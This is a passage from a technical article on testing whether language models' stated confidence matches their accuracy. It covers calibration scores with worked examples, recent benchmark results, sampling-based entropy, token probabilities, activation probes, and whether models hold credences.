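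The tester must also decide whether to ask for the answer and the confidence together. If the model gives both in one reply, the answer and any reasons for it are already in its input when it predicts the number, and a confidently worded argument makes a high number more likely. With a separate prompt, the tester can leave the reasons out, or include them and ask the model to look for flaws. The model then judges a finished answer, much as it would judge someone else's.

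When a model states its confidence matters for a similar reason. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards is about whether this particular answer is right. A model could reasonably state 60% confidence before solving an equation and 99% after substituting its solution back in. Developers have used both as training targets, but a tester who treats them as interchangeable will find disagreements that aren't errors.

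### Which questions, and how many

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, using an analysis plan set in advance. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on LSAT logic puzzles, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions.

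Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It doesn't require a special bias, because confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty will fall too little on hard questions and rise too little on easy ones. Michael and colleagues checked this with a task in which they could change only the difficulty. They gave a model a person's sex and minimum age, and asked it to guess the age at death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. With wider margins, the models tended towards underconfidence.

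Some tests select questions that models get wrong. Human experts reviewed exact-answer questions for Humanity's Last Exam only after several leading models had answered them incorrectly, and SimpleQA contains only questions that GPT-4 got wrong at least once. Even a question that looks ordinary may have been chosen because models get it wrong, so overconfidence on these tests partly reflects the selection. The tests are useful for comparing models, but they overstate how often a confident answer to an everyday question is wrong.

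Calibration may also depend on why a model lacks an answer. According to *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, models with similar accuracy can differ sharply in calibration, and partial or outdated memory leads to more overconfidence than complete ignorance. This fits the invented Karpathy paper, where the name was familiar but the fact was missing. A test with only obscure names would not detect that kind of error.

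A calibration test needs many answers at each confidence level, not just many in total. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 50% confidence. By chance, the share it gets right will differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points. The average difference falls to 4 points with 100 answers and about 1 point with 1,000. Calibration error counts differences in either direction, so they don't cancel out, and a small test makes even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

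Oliveira's exploratory study shows how much results can depend on a few items. On 12 factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confidence of 100 eleven times and 95 once, but the scoring program marked only eight answers right. On another 24 questions, with a scale from 1 to 10, the same model's confidence correlated with its accuracy (rank correlation 0.55, confidence interval 0.14 to 0.80). In the first set, the program marked a list of Nobel laureates wrong because the model had included a middle initial. Correcting that item would raise the model's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

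### Three scores and a worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 65 right, with these confidences:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 25 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 points |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. Testers first sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$ and $N$ answers in total,

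$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr| .$$

In this example, the score is $0.6\times 0.25+0.3\times 0.20+0.1\times 0=0.21$. A weakness of the score is that it depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between bins, especially when a model states only a few different confidence levels.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

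$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

A lower score is better. A right answer at 95% adds $0.05^2=0.0025$ to the sum, while a wrong one adds $0.95^2=0.9025$. The 18 confident errors contribute 16.2 of the total 27.25, and dividing that total by 100 gives a score of 0.2725.

The Brier score rewards honesty, which right-or-wrong grading does not. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, its expected score is

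$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2 .$$

Only the second term depends on the model's stated confidence, and it is smallest when $q=p$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The first term depends on the question and is largest when $p$ is one half, so a model can also improve its Brier score just by getting more answers right.

The AUROC compares each of the 65 right answers with each of the 35 wrong ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 804 pairs, and the two are tied in 997. Counting ties as half gives $(804+498.5)/2275\approx 0.57$, not much better than guessing.

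Now suppose the model corrects its numbers to match its record, or gives up and says 65% every time:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80% and 50% (the original) | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.57 |
| 70%, 60% and 50% for the same groups | 0 | 0.2230 | 0.57 |
| 65% for everything | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |

The last row has a much better Brier score than the original, but getting that score requires knowing only the model's average accuracy on the test. As with the model that always said 60%, perfect calibration here doesn't show self-knowledge about particular answers. The second row is hardly better than the last, because correcting the stated confidence doesn't change which answers get higher confidence.

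### Confidence that follows the prompt

Nearly constant confidence also occurs in practice. In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, predict from hospital records whether each of 300 patients would develop acute kidney injury. They used four prompts, which differed in whether they included four solved examples and whether they listed the factors that were most important in a conventional statistical model.

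| Prompt | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 49.0% | 0.856 |
| Records and list of factors | 52.0% | 0.856 |
| Records and solved examples | 68.3% | 0.937 |
| Records, solved examples and list | 75.3% | 0.939 |

The paper's summary reports a top confidence of 0.937. Adding the solved examples raised stated confidence by about eight points, but adding the list barely changed it, even where the list raised accuracy by seven points. So stated confidence depended mainly on the prompt's format. With the records alone, the model identified none of the patients who had the injury and still reported 86% confidence.

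Stated confidence carried almost no information about correctness in the study by Dasula and colleagues, where its AUROC with the solved examples was 0.533. They conclude that it carries none on this kind of data, which is slightly too strong. The study shows that stated confidence can fail almost completely, but it doesn't show that this is usual, because it covers only one small model on tables of medical data, a format in which language models tend to do badly.

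They also trained two outside systems to predict when the language model would be right, mostly from how its stated reasons compared with those of the statistical model. The simpler system had a calibration error of 0.043 and an AUROC of 0.551. The other had a larger calibration error, 0.080, but a higher AUROC, 0.710. A hospital that chose by calibration error would pick the simpler system, which barely distinguishes the language model's reliable predictions from its unreliable ones.

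### Does reasoning first make the numbers better?

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. The reasoning model did better on all the calibration measures in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (The published tables give identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which is probably a mistake, so the exact count is uncertain.)

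Greater accuracy doesn't explain the result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 got 57% right and the ordinary version 64%, yet the reasoning version had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). The ordinary models had a higher AUROC in a few multiple-choice comparisons, and Yoon and colleagues found that the answer options had helped these models judge whether they were right. The models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one.

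To see where the improvement came from, the researchers cut the traces off at each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level. On factual questions, the reasoning models' accuracy changed little along the trace, but their confidence steadily became more accurate. The non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives considered and the steps retracted from the traces of one reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. This raised the model's calibration error on trivia questions from 0.042 to 0.161 and lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734.

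Removing only hedges such as "maybe" raised calibration error to 0.109, but it also raised AUROC to 0.837. The model now said either 95% or 65% almost every time, and the answers at 95% were mostly right. So hedges seem to affect how high the model's stated confidence is more than which answers get higher confidence. The model also seems to base its confidence partly on the text it has just written. That can be useful, but it doesn't require any hidden knowledge of itself, and a careful reader of the same trace might do equally well.

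Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on five sets of questions. The models typically stated confidence above 85%, even when their answers were wrong. The researchers also varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little and calibration error rose much more. More reasoning improved calibration on average across the five sets, so the paper's claim that models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning" applies mainly where the extra reasoning doesn't produce many more correct answers.

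They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort. Accuracy on them is zero by selection, so calibration error equals average confidence. The rise doesn't prove that calibration became worse overall, because a model that gets more questions right should also become more confident, including on some questions it still gets wrong. The SimpleQA result is better evidence. Reasoning can't recover a date that the model never learned, but it can produce more text in support of a guess.

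The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things. Yoon and colleagues mostly compare reasoning with little or no reasoning in open models, and they made some models reason explicitly about their confidence. Mei and colleagues compare more reasoning with less in commercial models that already reason. When Yoon and colleagues similarly extended reasoning by adding "Wait" to the end of a trace, calibration didn't reliably improve either. GPT-5 showed the same pattern in a later test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

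Reasoning models were also better calibrated on Michael and colleagues' age-at-death task, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150 for the chat models, although both groups' guesses were about equally good. But the correct confidence on this task is a population statistic, which a model can work out from what it remembers of life tables. The result shows that reasoning helps a model calculate a probability, but judging whether its own memory is reliable may be harder.

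### Asking a model to review its reasoning

Mei and colleagues also gave a model its earlier trace in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In their example, a model answered with 75% confidence that the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a piece from Richard Serra in 1961. The correct year is 1969. When the researchers asked the model to find flaws in the trace, it identified a reliance on rough biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

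Neutrally asking for a new confidence estimate slightly increased the average calibration error, while asking for flaws generally reduced it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini improved, but Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Even the improvements are hard to interpret, because a prompt that asks for flaws may lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong. This reduces calibration error for any model that started out too confident. On StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, the harshest prompt slightly increased the error, as we would expect if confidence fell across all answers. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results whether the models had found their mistakes or had only become less confident overall.

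### Results for recent models

Calibration on very hard questions has improved since early 2025 but is still poor. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports calibration error alongside accuracy. It squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight, so the worked example would score 22 instead of 21. When the test came out, models got less than 10% right with calibration errors above 80. In the late-2026 table, the most accurate model gets 54.8% right with an error of 39, and the next gets 46.5% right with an error of 20.

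The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's figures for some models as of May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4% right with a calibration error of 51, GPT-5.4 Pro got 44.3% right with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 36.2% right with an error of 47. The most accurate of the three therefore had the largest calibration error. A model that got 46% right and stated 97% confidence in every answer would also have an error of 51.

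Results are much better on more ordinary work. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) asked 19 language models to label texts and state their confidence. The median calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 all had errors above 0.157. Calibration error doesn't measure whether the three Claude models were less confident in the labels they got wrong.

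ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that a model can't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guesses at random and honestly says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367, so a recent release date is no guarantee.

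A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. But the volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7%. If each had stated their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore improved the volunteer's score by about 0.10 and Gemini's by about 0.04. The volunteer seems to have been considerably better at telling which of their answers were right, though this is one person on one set of questions.

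Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) penalises wrong answers but not refusals, though it doesn't require models to state their confidence. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the original version launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a version with many of the easier questions removed.

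Fable 5.2 gets 79% right, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong and that it fails to give a full answer to the remaining 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. For two versions of Gemini 4, that rate is only 4%. However, a model can lower this rate by refusing often, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%. The balance between answering and abstaining can also shift between releases. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, which slightly lowered its net score.

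## Choosing a measure of the model's internal confidence

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy can show that the stated confidence is wrong, but not whether the model had better information than it expressed. Testing that requires a measure of the model's internal confidence. A tester can estimate it from repeated replies to the same question, from token probabilities, or from probes trained on the model's activations. Only the first method works with the replies alone. The choice matters because a model's stated confidence can match one measure and exceed another.

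### Repeated samples

If a model is unsure of an answer, it should give different answers when asked the same question again. In the simplest version, the tester asks perhaps ten times and uses the share of replies that agree with the most common one as the measure of confidence. This works well when the answers are numbers or option letters. With free text, the tester also has to recognise the same answer in different words.

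*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds that step. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure: sample several replies, group those that have the same meaning, and calculate how widely the replies are spread over the groups. Two replies go into the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) uses, a group with $n_k$ of the $K$ replies has the share $p_k=n_k/K$, and the semantic entropy is

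$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k .$$

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times when the Suez Canal opened. Six replies give 1869 in various wordings, three give 1859 and one gives 1896. The three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, which totals about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten replies with the same meaning would score 0, and ten that all differed in meaning would score $\ln 10\approx 2.30$.

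Entropy depends on how the disagreeing replies are distributed, as well as on the share that agree. If the other four replies had each given a different year, agreement would still be 60%, but the entropy would rise to 1.23. However, entropy describes the whole set of replies, so a user who gets "1896" gets a reply with the same score of 0.90 as a user who gets "1869". The share of replies that give the same answer, 10% for "1896", is a better estimate of the model's confidence in that answer.

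Long answers contain many claims, so *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores them one claim at a time. It sorts 25 fresh replies by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Entropy is still limited here because it is zero whether all 25 replies support the claim or all 25 contradict it.

The grouping rule can also change the result. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups replies when their similarity score exceeds 0.75. Two sentences that differ only in a date could easily pass that threshold. If all ten replies about the canal ended up in one group, the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0 without any change in the model.

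Sampling settings matter too. The software turns the model's raw score $x_i$ for each token into a probability using a setting called the temperature, $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}} .$$

Say a model has two possible one-word answers, with probabilities of 70% and 30% at $T=1$. At $T=0.5$ these become 84% and 16%, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.43. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the fewest most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5, only the first answer remains, and the entropy is zero.

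Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that the user chooses the sampling settings, whereas a model's confidence, if it has any, should be a fact about the model. They suggest using a temperature of 1 and discarding no tokens, which reproduces the probabilities the model learned in training. Studies often use lower temperatures, so their entropies aren't directly comparable.

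Semantic entropy fails more seriously when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the entropy is then zero. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 samples in addition to the model's most likely answer and called an error self-consistent if all 16 replies had the same meaning. On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors.

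The second result nearly follows from the definition, since an error with zero entropy can't score higher than a right answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause.

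Reasoning also makes errors more consistent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, which allowed him to compare the two modes using the same model parameters. Each model answered each problem eight times. On a set of competition mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model had a 0.38 chance of matching without reasoning and a 0.51 chance with it. The chance was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of questions.

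Even so, sampling remained useful. For each of the eight models Althoubi tested, entropy over the eight sampled answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88. Reasoning made the remaining errors harder to detect, but also made errors less frequent. Agreement among the samples predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning than without. For the smaller Qwen3 model, its AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 with reasoning on the competition problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 elsewhere.

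Althoubi also shows why a low AUROC on a multiple-choice test doesn't always mean the measure is bad. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% right on four-option science questions. If it knew the answers to 18% and guessed the rest at random, 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is $0.47\times 1+0.53\times 0.5\approx 0.74$. The observed 0.61 is still poor, but less so than it would be if the maximum were 1. The same ceiling applies to stated confidence and token probabilities.

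### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are cheaper, because a tester can read them from a single reply. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$ to a question $x$, the usual measure multiplies the probabilities of the tokens:

$$P(a\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(a_l\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{l-1}) .$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer. A one-token answer with probability 0.8 scores higher than a three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9, because $0.9^3\approx 0.73$. Averaging the probabilities per token reverses the order. Neither measure solves the problem with *Middlemarch*, where two correct names share the probability. A tester can avoid that problem by asking the model whether its finished answer is correct and reading the probability of "yes", although the second prompt has its own effects.

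All these measures assume that the probability of the answer's tokens reflects how likely the answer is to be right. That assumption is much less plausible once a model has written a reasoning trace $r$, because the measured probability is then $P(a\mid x,r)$, which depends on the trace. If the trace already contains "so the length is 3 inches", the model will almost certainly answer "3 inches", whether or not that is the length. The probability therefore mostly reflects how well the answer agrees with the trace.

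*The Cost of Reasoning* measured this effect in models that take images as well as text. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems. The scores show how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.43 | 0.22 |
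| Average entropy per answer token | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 64% to 70% but made its answer-token probabilities a worse guide to which answers were right. Agreement among samples became a better guide, because each sample has its own trace and a weak line of reasoning may go differently in another sample. But on a task of identifying cat and dog breeds, the score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26 with reasoning.

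To test the explanation, the researchers took 3,900 image questions for which the model's trace mentioned its eventual answer. They replaced every mention with a mask and recomputed the probability of the same final answer, so accuracy couldn't change. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the inflation. On the mathematics problems, masking random tokens lowered the score substantially, which suggests that masking also damages the argument and makes the test harder to interpret.

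Althoubi found a related effect in text-only models when combining six signals, including the answer's token probability, to predict whether answers were right. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the weight on token probability was +0.13 without reasoning and −0.18 with it. A negative weight means that, for given values of the other five signals, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong. It doesn't show that more probable answers were more likely to be wrong when token probability is considered alone. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes.

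A tester could read the probability before the reasoning begins, but $P(a\mid x)$ is then the probability that the model would give that answer immediately. If careful work leads the model to an answer it would not have guessed, a low starting probability isn't evidence of doubt about the result. Any report of token-probability confidence should therefore state what text was in the model's input when the tester read the probability.

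### How probes work

To build a probe, researchers run many examples through a model and save its activations at a chosen layer and token. These activations form a list of several thousand numbers, $h$. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds them up, and turns the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, but not the model, until $\hat{y}$ matches known labels. Researchers then test the probe on new examples. They usually prefer such a simple probe because a more powerful one might compute the label itself instead of reading it from the activations.

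A probe's labels determine what it measures. *Semantic Entropy Probes*, for instance, trains probes to predict semantic entropy, so the tester no longer has to draw ten samples for each question. But when the model makes the same error every time, semantic entropy is low, and an accurate probe would predict a low value too.

Tan and colleagues instead trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether its answers were right. The probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors. So the activations carried some information about errors that repeated sampling can't reveal. The AUROC on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on another.

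Tan and colleagues detected errors better by adding a probe on a second model that had read the first model's answer. Different models often make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. However, the combined probe no longer measures the first model's internal confidence, because it also uses information from the second model.

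A probe can also pick up something that merely accompanies the label. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts that weren't in their training data. They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, well below chance.

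Scores that far below 50% suggest that the probes largely ignored the "not" and responded to something like whether the earth, orbiting and the sun belong together. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%. Better training data might help, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that some ambiguity will remain because researchers can label only statements whose truth they know, and for these, "true" is hard to separate from "commonly believed" or "found in textbooks".

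They also tested a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It searches for a probe whose values for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, as the probabilities of two opposites should. The method also favors values close to 0 or 1, so even a successful probe wouldn't measure degrees of confidence. On LLaMA, the probes met both requirements but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the average value was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Many properties other than truth satisfy the same rule, because the probabilities of any proposition and its denial add up to 1.

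### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to investigate why stated confidence so often fails to match accuracy. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. In separate prompts, they instructed the model to only solve the problem, to rate its confidence without solving it, or to do both.

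Researchers measured how often the model got each question right in 50 attempts. They then trained a probe to predict that share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with measured accuracy at $r=0.80$ after the researchers grouped questions of similar accuracy. On new questions, the best probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy. A second set of probes, trained to predict the confidence the model would state, explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

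The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of activations, and *cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} .$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy direction and the stated-confidence direction was below 0.04 in every layer, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its likely accuracy but does not use it when it states a confidence.

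A cosine near zero does not by itself show that the accuracy and stated-confidence signals are separate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are also nearly perpendicular, and different sets of weights can sometimes extract the same information. Miao and Ungar therefore identified ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then removed one set at a time. Without the accuracy directions, the activations kept 96% to 99% of their original power to explain stated confidence. Without the stated-confidence directions, they kept 72% to 96% of their power to explain accuracy. The two signals therefore seem to be mostly separate, with some overlap.

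The researchers compared the average difference in activations between high and low stated confidence with the average difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between these two differences was at most +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but it reached −0.63, in a different layer, when the prompt asked for a solution and a rating together. With the joint prompt, activations typical of high stated confidence resembled those typical of questions that the model gets wrong.

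Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the design doesn't quite support that name. The joint prompt asks the model to rate its confidence before solving the problem, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before there is any reasoning trace to contaminate them. The result shows that asking for both tasks changes how the model represents the question. That is a reason to ask for confidence separately, but not evidence about the effects of a long trace.

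Their results also show how much the choice of proxy matters. On the mathematics problems, the probability of the answer token had a calibration error of 68 to 75 percentage points, compared with 15 to 36 points for stated confidence. A tester who used token probability as the internal measure would conclude that the model was more confident internally than it stated, while one who used the probe would find that much of the information needed for a better estimate was available. Estimators can disagree even about a single reasoning trace.

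The published cosines are for one 7-billion-parameter base model, and the study covers only questions with checkable answers. Larger or post-trained models may be organised differently, though the confidence directions from the base models also changed the numbers that the post-trained versions output. The accuracy probe may also be detecting how hard the question is, which an outside reader could judge too.

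### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that a probe could work almost perfectly yet not predict whether the final answer would be right. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In some versions, they replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without a reasoning mode.

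A linear probe distinguished corrupted from clean contexts with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. When the researchers left one kind of mistake out of the training data, the probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91, so it wasn't simply recognising particular kinds of mistake. Yet the models hardly ever expressed doubt. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the replies clustered at the two ends of the scale, where the error rates were indistinguishable from each other.

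Goel and colleagues then tested whether, among the corrupted problems, the probe gave higher scores to those where the corruption led to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance. Miao and Ungar's probe did predict accuracy, but the two studies don't contradict each other because the probes were trained on different labels. Goel and colleagues trained theirs to detect corruption, then used it to predict failure. Since it gave high scores to nearly all corrupted problems, it had little room to distinguish among them. A probe trained directly on final errors might have done better, but the study doesn't report one.

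The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, so there were few correct answers that corruption could turn wrong. The failure-prediction result therefore rests on much less evidence than the detection result.

In another experiment, the researchers had the models redo the corrupted step whenever the probe raised an alarm. The share of corrupted problems that triggered an alarm then fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy didn't improve accordingly. The signal the probe detected therefore doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the wrong answers. Goel and colleagues describe their result as "decodability, not causation", which is a weaker claim than the "knowing" in their title.

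### Whether decodable information is belief

Levinstein and Herrmann use an analogy to explain the difference between what a probe extracts from a model and what the model believes. Someone whose uncle's stock tips are always wrong can make good forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them and keeps investing according to his own view. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities because researchers penalised the probe for its errors. The accuracy of these probabilities doesn't show that the model holds them.

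Harding sets three conditions for an internal pattern to count as a representation of something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the system must use the pattern in doing its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the thing. Most probe studies test only the first. Goel and colleagues showed that information about corruption was present in the models, but their attempted repair gave some reason to doubt that the models were using it. Miao and Ungar found that adding the stated-confidence direction to the activations changed the numbers the models gave, which is evidence of use. They didn't run the same test on the accuracy direction, which the claim that the model "knows" depends on.

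Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a *credence*. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean it literally, as a mental state that helps explain what the model does. They find it plausible that language models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. If a probe can predict whether statements are true, the model's activations contain relevant information. But the model might not hold that information as a belief, and even if it did, the belief might not come in degrees.

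Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual methods would measure a model's credences, even if it had any. A stated confidence is one random draw from several numbers the model might have given. Repeated sampling reduces that problem, but nobody has shown how a credence would determine the spread of the answers. A token probability applies to a piece of text rather than to a proposition, so a 75% probability that the next word is "True" isn't obviously the same as a 75% credence that a claim is true.

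Others argue that a model that only predicts text can't have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict what people will write, so whether models do it is an empirical question. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, go further and argue that suitably trained models hold degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability. Because their claim is limited to models with suitable training, it doesn't settle whether ordinary assistants have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, have since proposed conditions that a representation should meet before researchers call it belief-like.

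People aren't a perfect standard of comparison either. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) describes a seminar in which a speaker answers an objection to the word "beliefs" by pointing out that people's beliefs may not be consistent, and that it isn't clear exactly what they are. This is a fair reply to anyone who would accept only a perfect measurement, but it doesn't show that any of the proxies for a language model measures a belief.

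Much of the research can proceed without settling whether a model has credences. If a probe predicts the model's errors on new questions better than the model's stated confidence does, the stated confidence leaves out useful information. To say that the model privately doubted its answer, a researcher would also have to show that the model uses that information.

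## Comparing the wording of a reasoning trace with internal confidence

A reasoning trace sounds hesitant in some places and sure in others, even when nobody has asked the model how confident it is. A tester can estimate the model's internal confidence at each step and check whether the wording matches it. The tester can also look for the point at which the model settles on an answer and check whether the text shows the decision at that point.

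### Scoring a trace step by step

Gani and colleagues split each trace into steps at blank lines, scored each step with their faithfulness formula, $F(s)=1-|D(s)-C(s)|$, and averaged the scores over the trace.

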